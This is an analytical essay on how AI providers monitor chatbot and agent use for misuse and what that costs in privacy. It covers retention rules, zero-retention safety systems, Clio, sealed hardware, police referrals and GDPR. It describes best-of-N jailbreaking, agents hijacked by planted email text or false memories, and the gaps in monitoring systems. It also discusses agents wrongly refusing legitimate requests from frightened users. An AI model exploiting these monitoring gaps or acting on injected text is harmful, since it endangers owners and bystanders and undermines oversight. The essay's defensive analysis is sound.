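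An agent could instead refuse only particular actions. Sorting messages that the user has already received reveals little that the user doesn't know, while searching for someone's new address or writing to them from a false account creates a new danger. An agent that sorted the messages but refused to search for the address would serve most victims and give a stalker less help. It would still fail some victims, such as one who needs an address to have court papers delivered, and a stalker could still use the sorted messages to keep track of what the other person had said.

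A wrongful refusal also causes harm that a provider may not see, because the person may move to a service with fewer safeguards. The operator of the covert research platform deliberately sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. A frightened person who is refused may also switch services without knowing what protections the new one lacks, or may give up on making the record.

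## What monitoring costs in privacy

To catch a user who spreads a harassment campaign over many conversations, a provider has to keep those conversations or something derived from them. It needs the content, because times and lengths alone don't show that someone asked for a former partner's address. It also has to keep the data long enough for a pattern to form and know which accounts are linked. When the software's result is uncertain, the provider may also want a person to read the text. All of this intrudes on the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong, and because misuse is rare, they can make up most of the people a detector flags.

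Monitoring an agent requires a longer record than monitoring a chatbot. If an email plants an address in an agent's memory in March and this leads to a payment in May, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will no longer have the email. Keeping logs for 90 days would preserve the evidence, but a thief who broke into them would find about three times as much of the owner's mail.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send a "safety identifier" with each request, a string that stands for one user. Developers create it by hashing the user's username or email address into a fixed code. OpenAI can then link one person's requests without learning their name. This protection is limited, because anyone who already has the email address and knows the hashing method can compute the same code and find the matching records, unless the developer included a secret value in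 the hashing.

### What an agent's records reveal

A chat log mostly contains what a person chose to type, while an agent's log can contain everything the agent read. For example, an agent asked to reschedule a dinner might search its owner's mail. If the search returns ten messages and only one is about the dinner, all ten still enter the model's context and can end up in the log. Logging only the owner's requests would keep the mail out, but the provider would miss most hijacking attempts, because the text that hijacks an agent is usually in the material the agent fetched.

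OpenAI's early browsing agent, Operator, had this problem in 2025. According to AiNews, it took screenshots of its browser as it worked but paused them at sensitive fields such as passwords. AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days* reports that OpenAI could keep chats and screenshots for 90 days after a user deleted them, compared with 30 days for ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the extra time to look for abuse of a new technology, but this meant longer retention for the riskier product, whose records were also more revealing.

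A provider can protect privacy by keeping less data. OpenAI's Atlas browser deletes a page's raw content as soon as it has summarized the page and keeps the summary for up to seven days, according to *ChatGPT browser assistants FAQs*, a digest of OpenAI's help pages by the vendor Magic Mirror Security. But a summary may leave out hidden text that an investigator would later need to see.

Priya hasn't agreed to any of this. An owner who accepts a provider's terms in effect accepts them for everyone whose messages are in the inbox, and those people can't protect themselves by avoiding agents. As a hypothetical example, if Priya writes to 50 people and each has a 5% chance of using an agent that reads mail, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

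Masking names would help people in Priya's position. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, an open model that replaces names, contact details, account numbers and passwords with labels. In OpenAI's sample email, the sender and the recipient both become the same label for a private person. A reviewer who saw only such text couldn't tell 50 messages to one person, which may be harassment, from one message each to 50 people, which may be a party invitation. Numbering the labels would preserve the distinction but make it easier to work out who each person is.

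### Who can read what, and for how long

Under *zero data retention*, the provider keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. In 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, both meant to combine zero data retention with a search for patterns. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, summarizes what large numbers of people do with Claude.

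| Arrangement | Who can read the content | How long it is available | Misuse that stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 30-day logs | The provider's software and authorized staff | 30 days, or longer for flagged content | Patterns over a month, including across linked accounts |
| Zero data retention | The provider's software, during the request | Not after the request | What a single request reveals |
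| Anthropic's required retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's software, and approved reviewers in controlled cases | 30 days, or up to two years for flagged content | Patterns over a month, including across linked accounts |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic's software and the customer's staff | 30 days, in the customer's cloud | Patterns over a month in the customer's traffic |
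| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's software and the customer's staff | No published period | Patterns across related requests |
| Clio | Anthropic's models; analysts normally see group summaries | As long as the underlying logs exist | Behaviour that many conversations share |
| Processing on the device | The owner | As long as the owner chooses | What the owner's own software looks for |
| Sealed hardware | The approved program inside it | Depends on the design | What that program looks for |

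Most people with a personal agent can't get the stricter arrangements. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic kept the prompts and answers of users on its consumer plans even before it introduced the 30-day rule for businesses. The public argument about retention has therefore mostly concerned banks, hospitals and software companies.

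OpenAI's *Data Usage for Consumer Services FAQ* lists several controls for personal accounts: temporary chats, memory settings, account deletion and a choice about whether OpenAI uses conversations to improve its models. According to Magic Mirror Security, OpenAI may still keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety monitoring.

A court can also override a company's deletion schedule. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. Records that were never kept can't be stolen or subpoenaed. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the order didn't affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

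### Anthropic's 30-day rule and what customers disliked about it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever customers used them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says this overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. The rule now also covers later models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

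Anthropic's main reason for retaining data is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone resubmits a prompt with small changes until the model complies. A check that doesn't store requests can't detect that it has received 300 near-copies. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread their work over many sessions. Anthropic also wants to detect stolen credentials, which protects the customer too. A thief using a company's login may stand out only when compared with the company's normal behaviour.

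These are good reasons to keep some record of past requests, but they don't establish that 30 days is the right period or that the provider must hold the full text. Anthropic's threat reports include cases that depended on linking accounts, such as the 29 accounts of one person in Bangladesh. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported how many attacks it catches with a month of logs that it would miss with a day's logs or by checking each request alone. Users therefore lose privacy for a benefit whose size they still mostly have to take on trust from the companies.

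By default, Anthropic's staff can't read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and every access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic says it doesn't train on business data without permission. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its specific criteria for deciding that something is unsafe or a cyberattack, so customers can't predict which conversations a person might read.

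By Anthropic's account, the businesses that objected generally accepted the purpose of the rule but did not want Anthropic to hold the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that adds another trusted data vendor may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Rules also limit who may see some information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

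In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". A few days later, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero retention. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention until the new system was ready. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as backing away after pushback from enterprises. The change is in tension with the risk report, in which Anthropic had called retention essential. Anthropic could reply that it chose which customers were eligible, kept its real-time classifiers running for them and reserved the right to end the arrangement.

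Anthropic released the new system on 23 November, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic разрешила клиентам хранить данные в собственном облаке* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Customers must still keep 30 days of data, but they can store it in their own cloud and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software runs in the customer's cloud and scans the data every 15 minutes for signs of cyberattacks. It alerts the customer, while Anthropic receives only a signal that there may be a threat and can't see the original requests.

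A scan every 15 minutes is fast for an investigation, but an agent can empty a mailbox in less time. Stopping such an action still depends on checks that run while the agent works.

### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes roughly this sequence:

1. A customer's request reaches the model, and OpenAI's existing automated checks examine that one interaction.
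2. The customer stores the content on its own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems compare related interactions and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, OpenAI receives a limited signal with the category and severity of the activity. The customer receives the full alert.
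5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account without reading the content.
6. The customer investigates in its own records. It can send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal or help with an investigation.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Either question could come from an honest researcher, but together they may point to an attack.

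The promise of zero retention has one exception. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if it flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

The third step is the hardest to assess. Software can't compare two conversations without reading them in some form, so it must either decrypt the content or keep something derived from it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Gogia considers the design feasible, since security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation, but thinks it is difficult to verify. A promise that OpenAI's staff can't see the content is also weaker than a promise that its systems can't see it.

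OpenAI said it would start rolling out the system and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports, citing Bloomberg, that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, but their participation doesn't let anyone else check how the system works. Outsiders can't verify the main privacy claim until OpenAI publishes the design or an independent auditor examines it.

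The preview covered eligible business and developer customers. It left out consumer ChatGPT plans, so it offered no protection to someone who used a dot through a personal account.

The system assumes that the customer and the suspect are different people, so extending it to personal agents would take more than changing who is eligible. In a bank, an alert about an employee goes to the bank's security team. If a person uses a personal agent to stalk a former partner, the customer is the stalker, and a full alert would mainly show that person what to avoid next time. OpenAI would learn the category and could close the account, but it would have no text to use in warning the former partner or answering an appeal.

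Hijacking differs from misuse by the owner because the owner is the victim. An alert with all the details should go to the owner, who can check whether a payment was genuine and delete a false memory from the agent. This design could therefore work well against outsiders who manipulate an agent but badly against owners who misuse one.

Even businesses have more work under this arrangement. According to Gogia, under the original policies Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants to keep the alert and have the customer handle the case. A bank has staff who can investigate, but a family that received the same alert would probably have to guess.

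### Learning from summaries, devices and sealed hardware

Clio is meant to show analysts how people use Claude without showing them the conversations. A model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model checks the summaries for private information before an analyst sees them.

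Grouping similar conversations can reveal coordinated misuse that is hard to see in individual requests. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although the individual requests did not obviously break its rules. The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides unusual cases. A case of one person monitoring a former partner might be absorbed into a large group about social media or fall into a group too small to display. To act on a suspicious group, investigators have to trace it back to accounts, and much of the privacy protection then depends on who has permission to do that.

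If data is processed on the owner's device, the provider receives nothing it can read. The device could keep a complete record of where each of the agent's memories came from and compare it with later payments, which is most of what an owner needs after a hijacking. But it would have only one person's data. If an attacker sent the same email to 100,000 agents, each device would have to recognize it alone, or the owners would have to share some information about what they received. An owner who misuses their agent can also switch off a detector that runs on their own machine.

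Sealed hardware is a compromise between processing data on the owner's device and processing it in the cloud. The data goes to the provider's computer, but the program runs in protected memory that the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, the owner's device requests a signed statement of which program is running, a step called remote attestation, and sends no data if the program isn't on an approved list. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali proposes combining such hardware with encryption so that safety checks don't need routine human access. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, so the company is at least exploring the idea, but the talk doesn't establish that Private Safety Processing uses it.

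Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it does only what it should. An approved program could still send out too much, so outsiders need to inspect its code and the signals it can produce. Narrow signals limit how much it can reveal. An alert with 20 possible categories and five severity levels has 100 possible values, which is less than seven bits of information. That is far too little to contain an email, though the alert also reveals which account it concerns and when. Such an alert also contains too little information for a fair appeal, so a wrongly accused owner would have to give up some privacy to prove innocence.

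Tetali also notes that detectors need frequent updates as attackers adapt, and outsiders must approve each new version. Owners stay exposed to new attacks while they wait for approval, but approving updates automatically would make the list of approved programs meaningless. Meta will have to solve much the same problem if it wants to detect manipulation in the encrypted version of Muse it has promised.

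### Human reviewers and reports to the police

Anthropic argues that human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms from automated monitoring, although under its new system the customer's staff do this. Agents add another reason for human review, because an outsider could hijack one and make it send threats. The log would then show threats from the owner's account, and an automated report could make the victim a suspect. A person who read the log might clear the owner, but would also see the owner's mail and information about everyone in it.

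In August 2025 OpenAI described how it handled ChatGPT users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. Software sent their conversations to a small team, which could ban the account and, if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes software that responds to acute distress by passing sensitive parts of a conversation to models better suited to calming the situation and suggesting sources of help.

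The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, tested the rule about threats to others. The shooter killed several people. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations involving violence. Staff considered telling the police at the time, but the company decided the account did not show a credible and imminent plan. It contacted the police after the shooting.

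Canadian politicians criticized OpenAI for keeping the information to itself. The company then changed its criteria for reporting accounts and told the Canadian government that it would now report the same account. It also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which it had not connected to the first.

Supporters of more reporting have a strong argument in this case. OpenAI had already read the conversations and considered them serious enough for a ban, so the privacy loss had already happened. The police could have looked for information that OpenAI lacked, such as earlier incidents or access to guns. California's Supreme Court applied a similar idea to therapists in 1976, when it ruled that they must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens.

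But a therapist knows the patient, while a provider sees text from a huge number of strangers, some of whom are writing fiction or venting. Suppose 1,000 banned accounts a year resembled the shooter's, and one of their owners would go on to attack someone. Reporting them all might prevent the attack, but it would also give the police the names and private writing of 999 people who would never have hurt anyone. Armed police might visit some of them during a mental health crisis. Others might stop telling an assistant about violent thoughts, including people it could have steered towards help. These numbers are invented. Judging OpenAI's decision fairly would require the real ones, which can't be estimated from a single terrible case.

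Privacy advocates also worry that a system built for emergencies will be used for other purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued that police should need a warrant to obtain people's chatbot conversations. When a company reports conversations voluntarily, it decides what to hand over, and police don't need a warrant. The privacy risk is greater with an agent, since its log might include years of messages from people the police have no reason to investigate.

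More surveillance would not obviously have changed what happened before Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's detection had worked on the first account and the disputed decision came afterwards. Zero retention would have removed most of the record that staff debated. A system like Private Safety Processing would have left them with only a category and a severity level, and few people would want to send the police to someone's home on that basis.

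### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Preventing abuse can be a legitimate purpose, but a provider that keeps whole inboxes for a month must still be able to explain why shorter logs or summaries wouldn't be enough.

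The Next Web describes logs held by a provider as "awkward to sign off under GDPR" and under the separate rules for health and financial records. Storing the logs with the customer makes it easier to control access, but the customer still has to justify keeping them. The law also covers hashed identifiers if the company that holds them can link them back to people.

The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so an owner who asks an agent to arrange a family dinner is probably exempt. The exemption doesn't extend to the provider that supplies the means of processing the data. Priya therefore has rights against the provider, despite never having used its product. The owner can't consent on Priya's behalf, so the provider would more likely have to show that its legitimate interest in security outweighs the intrusion. If the mail mentions Priya's health, religion or sexuality,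 the provider needs a further legal justification.

These rights are hard to use. The GDPR generally requires a company to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, except where this would take disproportionate effort. Finding everyone in an owner's inbox to tell them about the monitoring could require the provider to read and index more mail. If Priya asks what the provider holds, the provider may be unable to find the messages without searching other people's accounts for Priya's name.

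Reporting rules vary with the type of harm. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to search for it. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, Canadian privacy law allowed companies to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security, but didn't require them to. An emergency is also harder to recognize when a company has to decide whether to disclose than it is afterwards.

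### Where better design helps and where it doesn't

Some measures reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy without requiring anyone to decide whose safety matters more. This is easiest when the monitoring protects the agent's owner. A complete log on the owner's device, including where each memory came from, would help the owner recover from a hijacking without giving the provider a copy. Providers can also delete ordinary content sooner while keeping flagged evidence, hide bystanders' names until a reviewer has a reason to see them, and record each time a person opens a conversation.

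Independent audits would settle some of the remaining factual disputes. An auditor could test whether a provider's staff can obtain the keys, whether its software sends out more than the promised signal, and how many more attacks the provider detects with 30 days of data than with seven. If the difference were tiny, the case for keeping data longer would be weak, whatever one thinks about privacy.

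No design can keep a stalker's conversations completely secret from the provider and still give it enough evidence to warn the victim. Text that looks like a stalker's might belong to a victim who is collecting threats for a court, and a person may have to read it to tell the difference. Sealed hardware can ensure that only an approved program raises the alarm, but someone still has to decide what counts as alarming, who is told, and how many innocent people's conversations may be exposed to find one dangerous person. Providers currently make most of those decisions without any say from Priya.
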